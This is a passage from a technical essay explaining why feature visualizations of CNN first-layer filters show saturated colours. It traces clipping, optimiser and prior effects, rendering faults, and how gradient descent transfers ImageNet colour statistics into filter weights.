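Between these cases, stripes can produce a higher average response than a flat colour. For example, if vertical stripes are two pixels wide and alternate between 0 and 1, Sobel's kernel gives a response of 4 at half the positions and −4 at the other half. These responses sum to zero, as they do for a flat image. A ReLU sets the negative responses to zero, which raises the average to 2, while a flat image still gives 0. In general, with a ReLU, a pattern that produces a response P at half the positions and a negative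 response at the rest has a higher average than a flat colour with response F if P is more than twice F. Filters whose channel sums are close to zero meet this condition easily, provided their constant b is small.

A ReLU layer can produce both plain and striped images with the same objective. The plain ones tend to come from filters with large channel sums, and the striped ones from filters whose weights nearly cancel. Blurring makes plain colours more likely, because it weakens fine stripes at every step but leaves a uniform colour unchanged.

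### Eight saturated colours and the InceptionV3 palette

With three channels that can each end at 0 or 1, clipping permits only eight final colours for a flat image.

| Sign of red, green and blue sums | Final colour | In the reported InceptionV3 palette |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | White | No |
| − − − | Black | Yes |
| + − − | Red | No |
| − + + | Cyan | Yes |
| − + − | Green | Yes |
| + − + | Magenta | Yes |
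| − − + | Blue | No |
| + + − | Yellow | No |

The four colours that Badger reports for InceptionV3 are all on this list, so clipping could explain the palette. The network's filters could have dozens of different colour directions, including oranges and purples, and clipping would still reduce them to the same few corners of the RGB range.

The code in *Feature Visualization I* doesn't clip pixel values, but its ascent is long enough that they are probably clipped when the image is displayed. The step size falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over 300 steps, for a total of about 75. With a stride of 2, the average gradient on a pixel is a quarter of the channel sum, so each channel moves by about 19 times its sum. The example filter would change red by 9.4, green by 1.9 and blue by −7.5, while the displayable range is 1 wide. Starting from mid-grey, a channel would stay within that range only if its sum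 were smaller in magnitude than about 0.027.

A screen can only show values between 0 and 1, so Matplotlib, the usual plotting library for Python, clips such values to that range. If Badger had instead rescaled each image so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, the example filter would appear as (1, 0.56, 0), which is orange, and the limit of eight colours would not apply.

A fine grid appears in a minority of the images that Badger made without enlargement, which fits reasonably well with the expected effects of stride 2 and clipping. Stride 2 should produce a grid in the gradient of nearly every filter, but after clipping the grid should stay visible only where the four gradient values differ in sign. Enlarging the image changes which pixels fall under which weights, and blurring evens out neighbouring pixels, so both would weaken the grid.

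The grey images have a different cause. In PyTorch's version of InceptionV3, the first layer applies batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each filter's output, and then a ReLU. If a filter's responses to the random starting image are negative everywhere before the ReLU, the gradient is zero and repeated blurring turns the image plain grey. This agrees with Badger's explanation. A grey result therefore does not indicate the filter's preferred colour, and a different starting image might produce a strong one. The code in the post could make such cases more common because it passes the image to the first layer without normalising it. This shifts every response by a constant and can move some filters below the ReLU's threshold.

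Clipping explains why the colours are saturated and few, but not why these four appeared. If 12 of the 16 images had a colour and all eight colours were equally likely, the chance of seeing four or fewer colours would be under 2%. So either the signs of the channel sums are unevenly distributed, the sample was unusual, or the description by eye merged some colours. Real filters are unlikely to produce all eight colours equally often. For example, a filter along the orange–blue axis has a green sum near zero, so a small remainder determines whether the orange end becomes red or yellow and whether the blue end becomes blue or cyan.

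Three findings would refute the explanation:

- The colours in the images do not match the signs of the filters' channel sums, calculated with batch normalisation included.
- The unclipped values of a finished image lie well inside the range from 0 to 1.
- The same four colours dominate when the ascent uses a fixed-length constraint, under which intermediate hues are possible.

All three require only the public model and a few lines of code, but Badger's post does not report them. Although the clipping explanation has not yet been tested, it fits the published observations better than a learned palette does, mainly because it also accounts for the saturation.

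### Decorrelated colours and Fourier coordinates

Olah and colleagues chose decorrelated coordinates because they make difficult ascents work better, not because they show colours more faithfully. This change of coordinates, called preconditioning, affects which direction is steepest and how fast the ascent moves along each direction, but does not move the maxima.

Olah and colleagues decorrelate space as well as colour. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, plus a flat average colour. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. They optimise the strengths of these waves and scale them so that all frequencies have equal energy. The transform removes correlations between pixels but not between colours, so Olah and colleagues also need the colour matrix.

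This scaling strongly favours broad areas of colour. For an image 200 pixels wide, the PyTorch port of Lucid, *Feature Visualization*, multiplies the coefficient for the flat average colour by 141 and the coefficient for the finest checkerboard by 1, so an equal change to both coefficients alters the flat colour far more. If a ReLU filter could respond to either a plain colour or fine stripes, the procedure gives the plain colour a strong advantage from the start.

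After the inverse transform, the code multiplies the result by the colour matrix and applies a sigmoid, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Very small starting coefficients give a nearly uniform mid-grey. The sigmoid prevents hard clipping, but a linear filter still responds most strongly at one of the eight corners of the RGB cube, which the image can approach but never reach.

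The method for updating the coefficients also affects the colour. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides the gradient of each coordinate by a running measure of its size, so that all coordinates move at similar speeds. For the example filter, the gradients along the three colour axes are 0.049, 0.081 and −0.007. Adam's first steps depend mostly on their signs, so the colour moves by

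$$M\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.33\\0.32\\0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

Adam produces a pale yellow here, whereas ordinary gradient steps produce beige. This is because Adam gives the weak green–magenta component as much influence as the others, and in this case that component adds green.

Because the procedure uses Adam, it also matters that the article describes a Cholesky decomposition while the code uses principal directions. In *How to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, Alexander Chebykin points out that either method can produce a square root of the covariance. Ordinary gradient steps give the same colour with both, because the result depends only on the product MMᵀ, but Adam's steps depend on the coordinates. With the Cholesky factor of the same covariance, Adam's first steps for the example filter move the colour by about (0.28, 0.14, −0.02), a light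 orange. Participants in the thread also wondered why the code divides the matrix by the length of its longest column. This division changes the speed of the ascent but not the hue.

Olah and colleagues leave open whether preconditioning merely speeds up the ascent or also regularises it, by steering the search towards some solutions and away from others. They have evidence for both. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is slow and has not yet converged. But preconditioning still seems to reduce fine patterns even without any other regularisation. This can happen when an objective has many local maxima, because changing the coordinates can change which maximum the search reaches.

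If the displayable range is the only limit when visualizing a linear first-layer filter, the objective has no competing local maxima, and yellow is the best colour for the example filter in any coordinates. A beige image then means that the ascent stopped early. If the limit is instead a fixed length measured in the decorrelated coordinates, the best colour changes to beige, so the coordinates do regularise the result. Adding a ReLU brings back competing patterns, so the original question is open again. Reporting how the colour changes with the number of steps would help to distinguish a slow ascent from a changed optimum.

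### Priors that bring in training-set colours

Many visualization methods also use a prior, a built-in preference for images that look natural. Decorrelated coordinates include only a few statistics of the photographs. Other priors include much more information about them, and some can add a colour that the unit didn't require.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, show why such methods seemed necessary. They produced six images with different overall colours whose features in a deep layer of the network differed by less than 1%. The deep features hardly constrained the overall colour, so optimisation could produce almost any. To address this, they penalised the distance between patches of the optimised image and natural patches from a database. To visualize a class, they took the natural patches from validation photographs of that class. To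 reconstruct an image from its deep features, they used a database of one million pairs, each containing a feature vector and a 67-by-67-pixel colour patch. Averages of the ten closest matches recovered the colour distribution well.

For a deep unit, the patch-matching prior supplies colour that the features leave undetermined. A first-layer filter with large channel sums does distinguish colours, so the same prior would work against its preference. If the filter responds most strongly to a saturated magenta that is rare in photographs, patch matching would pull the image towards a duller colour, and a viewer would underestimate the preference.

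Learned generators have a stronger effect. They are separate networks trained to produce realistic images, and the optimiser searches only among their outputs. Olah and colleagues consider the results the most photorealistic but warn that it may be unclear what comes from the model and what comes from the prior. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) call it impossible to separate the two. If a generator trained on photographs rarely produces a uniform magenta field, the absence of one from a visualization is only weak evidence that the filter doesn't prefer magenta.

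Fel and colleagues propose MACO, a method that does not use a learned generator. It separates each wave in an image's Fourier transform into its magnitude (strength) and phase (position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases, so the image always has a natural balance of broad and fine detail.

For a linear first-layer filter, that constraint would make the visualization show an average colour taken from the photographs, whatever colour the filter preferred. At stride 1, ignoring border effects, the channel total depends only on the image's average colour, which is the flat component of the Fourier transform. Fixing the magnitude of this component in each colour channel fixes the average colour, apart from its sign. Changing the other phases would rearrange the pattern without raising the total. A larger stride,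 a ReLU or a later colour transformation would weaken this conclusion. The paper's formulas describe single-channel images, and its experiments cover transformers and deeper units, so the prediction for the first layer remains untested.

In the paper's measurements on one vision transformer, the full method reached an average class score of 5.1. Removing the transparency mask, random cropping and noise raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less similar to photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images. Showing a preference for a rare colour would require such a departure.

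*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that the procedure can change the colours while the network stays the same. The paper's method generates images that a network assigns to a chosen class. At each step, it randomly rescales and shifts the three colour channels so that the solution cannot rely on one exact colouring. The resulting images have recognisable objects in unnatural colours. In the paper's comparison, DeepInversion produced natural-looking colours. This earlier method penalises differences between an image's features and the averages and variances that batch normalisation stored during training. When DeepInversion was run on images made by the paper's own method, the objects largely remained and the colours became more natural.

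This result is for class images and does not carry over directly to first-layer filters. For a linear filter, the random shift drops out of the gradient, and the random scaling multiplies all three channel sums by the same factor on average, so the expected hue would not change. DeepInversion's penalty would matter more, because it pulls each first-layer filter's average response back towards its average on the training images, while activation maximization pushes the response as high as possible.

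### Rendering faults

An image whose stored values are correct can still display in the wrong colours, for example if the program doesn't de-normalise them. A program that optimises normalised values must multiply them by the standard deviations and add the means before displaying them. The PyTorch port avoids this step by building a displayable image first and normalising a copy for the network.

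If a program omits the conversion and the display clips the values, mid-grey appears as (0.07, 0.20, 0.42), a dark blue. The orange from the example becomes (1, 0.64, 0), a slightly purer orange, so a viewer would not suspect an error. The pale warm tone has normalised values above 1 in all three channels, so it appears white. The error therefore tints neutral areas blue but removes blue from strongly orange ones, and no single correction by eye can undo it.

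Swapped colour channels are harder to notice because the picture still looks like a plausible set of colour filters. OpenCV, a widely used image library, stores blue first and red last, while most other software puts red first. If a program mixes the two orders only when displaying an image, the example's orange (1.0, 0.6, 0.1) becomes a sky blue (0.1, 0.6, 1.0), and yellow becomes cyan. Black, white, green and magenta stay the same. The swap reverses the orange–blue axis, which is the strongest colour axis of the photographs, but leaves the light–dark and green–magenta axes almost unchanged.

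A hidden swap would affect only cyan in the InceptionV3 palette. The true colour would be yellow, making the palette yellow, magenta, green and black. Nothing in Badger's post suggests such a fault, but it could not be detected from the palette alone. Running a photograph with familiar colours through the same conversion and display code would expose both a swap and missing de-normalisation.

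## How gradient descent transfers colour statistics to the filters

A filter's colour preference lies in its weights, regardless of how a visualization draws it. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of image patches to every first-layer filter, so the weights grow faster in directions along which the patches vary more. For ImageNet's colours, this should favour light–dark contrast early in training and the two hue axes later.

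### Every update is a weighted sum of patches

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

For a first-layer filter, the calculation follows from the definition of convolution. The response at position (i, j) contains the weight w_c(u, v) multiplied by the pixel value beneath it, so a small change in the weight changes the response in proportion to that pixel value. If δ(i, j) is the rate at which the loss changes with the response, the chain rule gives

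$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c(u,v)} = \sum_{i,j} \delta(i,j)\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v)$$

With all the filter's weights in one vector w, and the pixels beneath it at position (i, j) in another vector p(i, j), a step of size η is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_{\text{images}} \sum_{i,j} \delta(i,j)\, p(i,j)$$

The labels and the later layers affect the filter only through the numbers δ, which determine the size and sign of each patch's weight. The preprint *Why do CNNs Learn Consistent Representations in their First Layer* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) proves that if a filter starts close enough to zero, it is a weighted sum of training patches at every later step of training, regardless of the rest of the network. The same equation holds for deeper layers, but their "patches" are outputs of earlier layers and change during training, while the first layer's patches are fixed pieces of photographs.

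A small invented example shows how such a sum can produce a colour-opponent filter. Suppose a filter starts at zero and the training data contain one orange patch (1, 0.5, 0) and one mid-grey patch (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A stronger response to the orange patch would lower the loss (δ = −1), and a stronger response to the grey patch would raise it (δ = 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights at each position change by

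$$0.1\,(1,\ 0.5,\ 0) - 0.1\,(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5) = (0.05,\ 0,\ -0.05)$$

The gradient step subtracts one patch from the other, so the filter now has a negative blue weight even though neither patch contains a negative amount of blue.

Training can't add colour to the filters that the patches lack. If every photograph were grey, with equal values in all three channels, each update would change the red, green and blue weights equally, and any hue in the filters would be left over from the random starting weights. This holds for ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates are not exact sums of patches.

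Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues argue in *Scratching the Surface* (2026) that first-layer updates can be simple enough for properties of the whole dataset, such as colour distribution, sharpness and noise, to stand out in the filters. They give a simple mathematical justification and demonstrate the effect across several standard convolutional networks and datasets.

The sum of patches suggests how noise could interfere with colour in particular. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each channel adds a variance of 0.0025 in every colour direction. Based on the figures derived earlier from Lucid's colour matrix, this raises the light–dark variance by about 1% but the green–magenta variance by about two thirds.

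How strongly each colour axis affects the filters depends on δ. If δ is unrelated to colour, the contributions along an axis largely cancel, and the typical remainder is proportional to the standard deviation of the patches along that axis. For Lucid's light–dark, orange–blue and green–magenta axes, the standard deviations are 0.46, 0.13 and 0.06, a ratio of about 7.5 : 2.1 : 1. If δ correlates with hue, for example because the network must distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, the contributions along that hue add up and can exceed what the variances alone would predict.

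### The energy profile

That argument covers a single step. Over many steps, the numbers δ change as the network improves, and Chowers and Weiss work out the result for a simplified network. They describe it with an energy profile, which measures how much weight a set of filters places on each principal component of the image patches:

$$e_i = \sqrt{\sum_{k} \left(w_k \cdot u_i\right)^2}$$

Here w_k is the k-th filter and u_i is the i-th principal component, a pattern with length 1. The product w_k · u_i is large in magnitude when the filter resembles the pattern or its negative. For 3 by 3 colour filters, the profile has 27 numbers, however many filters the layer has. Chowers and Weiss compare two networks by the correlation between their profiles, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights.

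The simplified network has one layer of filters and no ReLU. Its output for a two-class problem is the average response over all positions and filters, and training minimises the squared error. The formula also requires two assumptions: the labels are uncorrelated with the principal components of the patches, and the patches within an image are uncorrelated with one another.

Because the network only averages, its answer depends on the average filter applied to the average patch of the image. Every filter therefore receives the same gradient, and the principal components evolve independently. The average filter's weight on component i after t steps is

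$$\bar{w}_i(t) = \frac{1 - (1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t}{\sigma_i^2}\; b_i$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the patches along the component and b_i measures how the component varies with the label in the training data. Uncorrelated labels still leave a chance correlation in any finite dataset, and its typical size is proportional to σ_i. Substituting this for b_i gives the shape of the profile:

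$$e_i(t) \propto \frac{1 - (1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t}{\sigma_i}$$

Chowers and Weiss's formula also has a random term from the starting weights, which vanishes as those weights approach zero.

Early in training, the numerator is close to ηtσ_i², so the profile is proportional to σ_i, as it is after a single step. Growth along a component slows as the network learns what that component can contribute to the answer, soonest for components with large variance. In the limit, the profile is proportional to 1/σ_i, because a weak signal needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the answer. Multiplying each component by 1/σ_i is whitening, so after enough steps the filters as a set whiten their input.

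Between these limits, the profile has a single peak. For small steps, (1 − ησ²)^t is approximately e^(−ηtσ²), and the derivative with respect to σ is zero at a variance of about 1.26/(ηt), where the profile peaks. As training continues, the peak moves from strong components to weak ones.

The assumptions leave two gaps that matter for colour. The first is that an actual chance correlation can differ from the typical one. Chowers and Weiss argue that, with enough data, the size of b_i is very likely to be proportional to σ_i. In their derivation, however, the mean and spread of |b_i| shrink at the same rate as images are added, so the spread stays at about 76% of the mean. The proportionality therefore holds on average, but not in each run. A network with many classes has many such correlations, which probably even out the differences.

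The formula also treats patches as uncorrelated, but neighbouring patches in a real photograph overlap, and almost every pixel appears once at each position in a patch. Fine patterns therefore cancel in the average patch, which is nearly uniform and shows the photograph's mean colour. Without the assumption, the relevant colour variance in the simplified network would be the variance between the mean colours of photographs, which is smaller than the variance between pixels and may be distributed differently among the axes.

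### How well the formula fits real networks

Deep networks with ReLUs violate most of these assumptions, so Chowers and Weiss tested the formula against such networks, holding the learning rate constant and searching for the number of steps that gave the best match. The correlation between formula and network averages about 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for networks trained on CelebA, a set of face photographs. For random starting weights, the correlation is about 0.1.

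These fits are strong for a formula with one adjustable number, the number of steps. The result for random weights shows that adjusting it can't make the formula match every set of filters. But because the number of steps is chosen to fit the filters, the fit tests only the shape of the profile and provides no independent evidence that a network has reached a particular stage.

The first version of the preprint reported much weaker fits, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.57 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The formula in that version used the relation between the actual labels and the average patches. The later formula assumes there is no such relation and fits better. The comparison is suggestive, though the two versions don't test exactly the same networks.

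Chowers and Weiss conclude in the published abstract that the first layers of common networks perform approximate whitening. If this extends to colour, training gives the network much of what whitening the images' colours would have provided.

It is less clear whether the formula extends to colour. Chowers and Weiss computed their components from RGB patches, so the profiles include hue, but they interpret the components as spatial frequencies and their appendices don't analyse colour separately. Hue could account for much of the profile. Ruderman and colleagues found that every component of their 3 by 3 patches belonged to one of three colour directions, two of which vary in hue. Each direction has nine components, one for each pattern that nine positions allow, so 18 of the 27 components vary in hue. If ImageNet patches divide as cleanly, a formula that failed badly on hue would probably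 not reach 0.90. It could still be wrong about the few components that represent uniform colours, which determine a filter's channel sums.

### Applying the formula to the colour axes

The calculation below applies the formula to the three colour axes of single pixels, with variances of 0.213, 0.016 and 0.0038. It is an extrapolation that Chowers and Weiss did not make. For step size times number of steps equal to 50, the weight on the orange–blue axis is

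$$\frac{1 - e^{-50 \times 0.0162}}{\sqrt{0.0162}} = \frac{0.555}{0.127} \approx 4.4$$

The same calculation gives 2.2 for light–dark and 2.8 for green–magenta.

| Step size × steps | Light–dark | Orange–blue | Green–magenta | Most weight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 1 | Light–dark |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | Orange–blue |
| No limit | 1 | 3.6 | 7.5 | Green–magenta |

Only the ratios within a row are meaningful. Orange–blue overtakes light–dark when the product reaches about 20, and green–magenta overtakes orange–blue at about 155. Lucid's matrix is rounded, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 140 to 180.

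The order in which the axes lead doesn't depend on the exact figures. The peak of the profile moves steadily from large variances to small ones, so if the formula holds, each axis must lead for a time, and the variances only determine when. Normalising the images multiplies all three variances by about 20, so the same stages occur after about a twentieth of the steps.

A filter set with most of its weight on orange–blue can still respond mainly to lightness when it processes photographs. Along each axis, its responses typically vary by the weight times the standard deviation. At a product of 50, this gives 1.00 for light–dark, 0.56 for orange–blue and 0.17 for green–magenta. An optimised image can therefore be strongly coloured even though hue causes less than half of the variation in the layer's responses to photographs.

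Direct measurements of ImageNet's components show the same order of axes, but with relatively stronger hue axes. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) cropped the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to the labelled objects, reduced them to 40 by 40 pixels and computed the principal components of the whole pictures. The strongest component separates dark images from bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. An orange versus sky-blue component is fourth, with 3.3%, and a violet versus green one is twelfth, with 1.24%. With these variances, the formula gives 4.4 : 1.6 : 1 at the start and 1 : 2.7 : 4.4 in the limit, so the shift is still from lightness to hue, but smaller.

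The components ranked second, third and fifth are broad light–dark patterns: an object against its background, top against bottom, and left against right. The formula treats a pattern and a plain colour of equal variance alike. If the components of filter-sized patches rank similarly, orange–blue should gain weight at about the same time as the stronger light–dark patterns. This would help explain why ImageNet networks develop edge filters and colour filters side by side.

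Alsallakh and colleagues also sampled 3.1 million patches of 11 by 11 pixels, the size of AlexNet's first-layer filters, and displayed the patches' 15 strongest components next to AlexNet's 96 filters. They observed that the colour filters largely follow the two colour dimensions among those components. This is the closest available comparison between ImageNet's colour axes and learned filters, but it rests on visual inspection of one network. The picture also normalises each filter's colour intensity separately, so it can't show which axis has more weight.

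The colour balance is different in Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. The green–violet axis is not among its 15 strongest components, while orange–blue is mixed into four of them. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely violet dominates a scene. If variances control the weights, a network trained on Places365 should take longer than an ImageNet network to develop green–magenta filters, but none of these studies tests this prediction.

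### Why filters align with the patches' components

The formula applies to a linear network. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved a weaker result for networks of any depth, with or without ReLUs, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). If the labels are random, the starting weights have no preferred direction, and the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the trained filters have, on average, the same principal components as the inputs.

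The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing only the orange–blue part of every input gives an equally likely dataset. The starting weights have the same symmetry, and the random labels are independent of colour. Training on the reversed data therefore gives reversed filters. So a filter that combines light with orange is as likely as one that combines light with blue, and across many filters the light–dark and orange–blue weights are uncorrelated. The same argument applies to every pair of components, so the components of the filters match those of the inputs.

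These assumptions also imply that the average filter is zero, and that filters are as likely to prefer blue as orange, and green as magenta. The covariance of the images determines the axes along which filters develop preferences, but not which end of an axis a filter prefers. An excess of orange over blue filters would have to come from the labels, from chance, or from features of the data that covariance leaves out. Such features exist because real colour distributions are not Gaussian and are rarely symmetrical.

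Maennel and colleagues tested the alignment on CIFAR-10, where the assumptions hold only approximately. Throughout training, with both random and real labels, the filters of a small convolutional network stayed much closer to the patches' components than to a random set of directions. They explain the result for real labels by the fact that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is nearly independent of what the image shows. They also trained 70 networks on random labels, each with 64 first-layer filters, and computed the components of all the filters together. Some of these components matched a single patch component, and others matched a blend of two. They add that the alignment is not obvious in individual filters.

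Alignment does not determine how much weight each component receives. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the weight first rises with a component's standard deviation and then falls, with both real and random labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest informally that the network learns components with large variance faster, but that very strong components would overwhelm the others, and training compensates for this. Chowers and Weiss's formula has the same single peak, so the measurements by Maennel and colleagues, a separate group, support its general shape. Chowers and Weiss point out that alignment alone is weak evidence of learning, because random starting weights also satisfy the definition.

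### Sensitivity to common hues

Neither group measured hue directly. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, did. They showed ImageNet networks images of one uniform colour and calculated how much a layer's output changed when the hue changed slightly. Their measure for a layer with outputs y_k is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

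where θ is the hue, an angle on the colour circle. They averaged the result over strong and bright colours and compared it with a count of hues in the ImageNet training images over the same range of colours.

The layers of ResNet-18 were more sensitive to changes around hues that are common in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues retrained the network on images with hues rotated by 90 degrees, the sensitivity curve shifted correspondingly. The labels were the same, so the colours of the images must have caused the shift. However, they tested one network per condition and report no statistics across repeated runs.

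Their explanation is that gradient descent learns features with large variance first, and training ends before the network has learned the rest equally well. They derive this for linear networks, including deep ones. In supervised tasks, how fast a network learns a feature depends on both how much the feature varies in the images and how strongly it correlates with the labels. To separate the two influences, they trained a network to classify the orientation of striped patterns and added noise to the labels so that every orientation carried the same total information. The first layer was still more sensitive to the common orientations. A network does not learn a feature that provides no information about the labels, even if the feature is common. It can still learn from random labels, because a finite set of them has chance correlations with every feature.

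Benjamin and colleagues' explanation agrees with Chowers and Weiss's formula early in training but differs from it later. In their main example, a network learns to reproduce its input, and all components approach the same weight, though strong components have more weight until the end. In the classification network that Chowers and Weiss analyse, weak components eventually receive more weight than strong ones. Long training therefore does not always leave a network more sensitive to common features, and the outcome depends partly on the task.

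The hue result also doesn't directly show which colours first-layer filters prefer. Benjamin and colleagues measured the outputs of residual blocks, each of which contains several convolutions and ReLUs. High sensitivity around orange means the output changes quickly when orange turns redder or yellower. The output of a unit that responds most strongly to orange may change little there, because a smooth response curve is flat at its peak.

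The measure would hardly distinguish hues if the filters only computed weighted sums. On the colour circle Benjamin and colleagues used, only one channel changes at a time. From red to yellow only green changes, from yellow to green only red, and from green to cyan only blue, after which the sequence repeats. In each sixth of the circle, a filter's response to a uniform colour therefore changes at a rate set by the sum of its weights for the changing channel. Before any ReLU, the sensitivity of the whole first layer could take only three values and would be the same for opposite hues. If a measured curve follows the hue counts more closely than this, ReLUs and later convolutions must have contributed.

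Their training settings also show why the colour-axis calculation can't be used to work out when in training each change happens. They used a step size of 0.1 for the first 30 of 90 passes through ImageNet, with 256 images per step. That is about 150,000 steps, so the step size multiplied by the number of steps is about 15,000, far beyond the value at which green–magenta becomes the strongest axis. But the formula doesn't account for how the network's many later layers rescale the gradient. Taken literally, the figure would suggest complete colour whitening, which no measurement confirms.

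### One profile, many sets of colours

An energy profile sums the squared weights of all filters, so it can't show which filter has which colour. For example, two hypothetical pairs of filters can have the same profile even though their colours differ. Both pairs are built from an orange–blue axis and a green–magenta axis of equal length. In the first pair, each filter follows a different axis. In the second pair, both filters mix the two axes equally, but one adds the magenta direction and the other subtracts it.

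| Pair | Channel sums: red, green, blue | Colour drawn with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | Orange |
| 1 | 0.41, −0.82, 0.41 | Magenta |
| 2 | 0.79, −0.58, −0.21 | Red |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.58, −0.79 | Yellow |

Both pairs put a squared weight of 1 on each hue axis and 0 on the light–dark axis, so their profiles are identical. Reversing all the signs would also leave the profile unchanged, but it would turn orange into blue and magenta into green.

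The linear model also cannot divide colours among filters. All its filters receive the same gradient, so each ends up as its starting weights plus a shared pattern. If the starting weights were close to zero, the filters would become almost identical and their optimised images would all have the same colour. Filters in real networks become different because ReLUs and later layers give each filter its own values of δ.

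Alsallakh and colleagues mention a criterion, statistical independence, that could select one set of filters from the many with the same profile. Independent component analysis finds directions whose signals are as independent as possible, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. Applied to patches of natural images, it produces localised striped patterns much like AlexNet's greyscale filters. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that the greyscale filters also maximise independence. They don't test this for the colour filters, and resemblance alone doesn't show that training follows the criterion.

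The green and magenta in the InceptionV3 palette are the two ends of the axis that the formula favours late in training, so they fit a long-trained network. But the same profile could have produced red and yellow instead, so it does little to determine which colours appear.

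## Experiments that change the labels, images, task or architecture

The energy-profile formula assumes that any relation between labels and colours is due to chance, so it can't show how much the labels matter in a real network. Researchers have tested this more directly by changing one part of the training and comparing the resulting networks. Differences in how strongly the labels depend on colour explain most of the apparent disagreement among their results. Replacing the true labels with random ones changes the first layer little, while some tasks produce almost nothing but colour filters and at least one produces none.

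### Random labels and frozen filters

To compare true and random labels, Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, an image classifier, on three datasets. Nothing in a photograph helps to predict a random label, so the network can only memorise the images. If the first layer developed its energy profile because that profile is useful for recognising objects, random labels should produce a different one. The table gives the correlations between energy profiles for this comparison and four others in the same paper.

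| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Random labels and untrained weights | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The networks trained on random labels ended close to those trained on true labels and far from their own starting weights. This contradicts an earlier proposal by Bansal and colleagues that training on random labels leaves the first layer similar to a random one.

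The labels still have a small effect on the profile. The profiles of two networks trained with the same kind of labels but different starting weights correlate at 0.97 or higher, while changing the labels lowers the correlation to between 0.90 and 0.96. Some of this difference may come from training length, because networks typically need more steps to memorise random labels and the profile changes with the number of steps.

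A correlation of 0.90 is also compatible with a large change in a single colour. Suppose two profiles of 27 components are identical except for one component, which has an average weight in the first profile. That component can differ by 2.6 standard deviations of the first profile before the correlation falls to 0.90 (this calculation is not from the paper). Random labels could therefore change the weight on uniform green–magenta considerably without much effect on the published correlation.

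In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. In the deep networks, loss and accuracy on both training and test images were almost the same as with a trained first layer. Good performance therefore does not require the first layer to learn a colour preference.

The experiment shows that the networks can do the task without learned first-layer filters, but not that they can do it without colour. The layer computes 64 weighted sums of the 27 pixel values in each patch, and 64 random sums are almost always enough to recover all 27 values. A later layer could combine these sums to recover the difference between orange and blue, although the ReLU makes this harder.

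### Labels that depend on the image statistics

Chowers and Weiss also tested labels that depend on one principal component of the patches. For each image, they calculated the total energy along the component u:

$$E = \sum_j \left(p_j \cdot u\right)^2$$

where the p_j are the image's patches. They sorted all CIFAR-10 images by this number and divided them into ten equal groups, which became the new labels. They repeated this for each of the 27 components.

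Networks trained on these labels no longer had the same profile as networks trained on random labels. The correlation fell to around zero for the fifteenth component, and the drop was larger for components on which random-label networks place little weight. Labels can therefore reshape the first layer if they depend on something that the first layer can measure.

Squaring removes the difference between the two ends of a component. If u were uniform orange–blue, strongly orange and strongly blue images would receive the same label, so the network would have to detect either colour. A linear network could not learn this if the two ends were equally common, so the result depends on the ReLUs and later layers that the formula omits.

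To explain why true labels behave like random ones, Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between the labels and the patch components in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet classes. The correlations were all close to zero, but part of this is due to the way the calculation treats rare classes. If a class makes up a fraction f of the images and lies d standard deviations above the others on a component, the correlation is about

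$$r \approx d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

A shift of one standard deviation towards orange gives a correlation of 0.3 with ten equal classes, but only 0.03 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Near-zero correlations are therefore reasonable evidence that none of the ten classes has a strong colour of its own, but they would be much weaker evidence in the full dataset.

A correlation of 0.03 can also have a large effect on training. Chance correlations in a dataset of N independent images are typically about 1/√N, which is 0.0045 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 0.0009 for ImageNet's 1.2 million. A real correlation of 0.03 in ImageNet would be over 30 times the chance level. So for classes with a typical colour, the formula's assumption could fail even though a plot of the correlations looks flat. The assumption may not fully explain the agreement observed between true and random labels on the smaller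 datasets.

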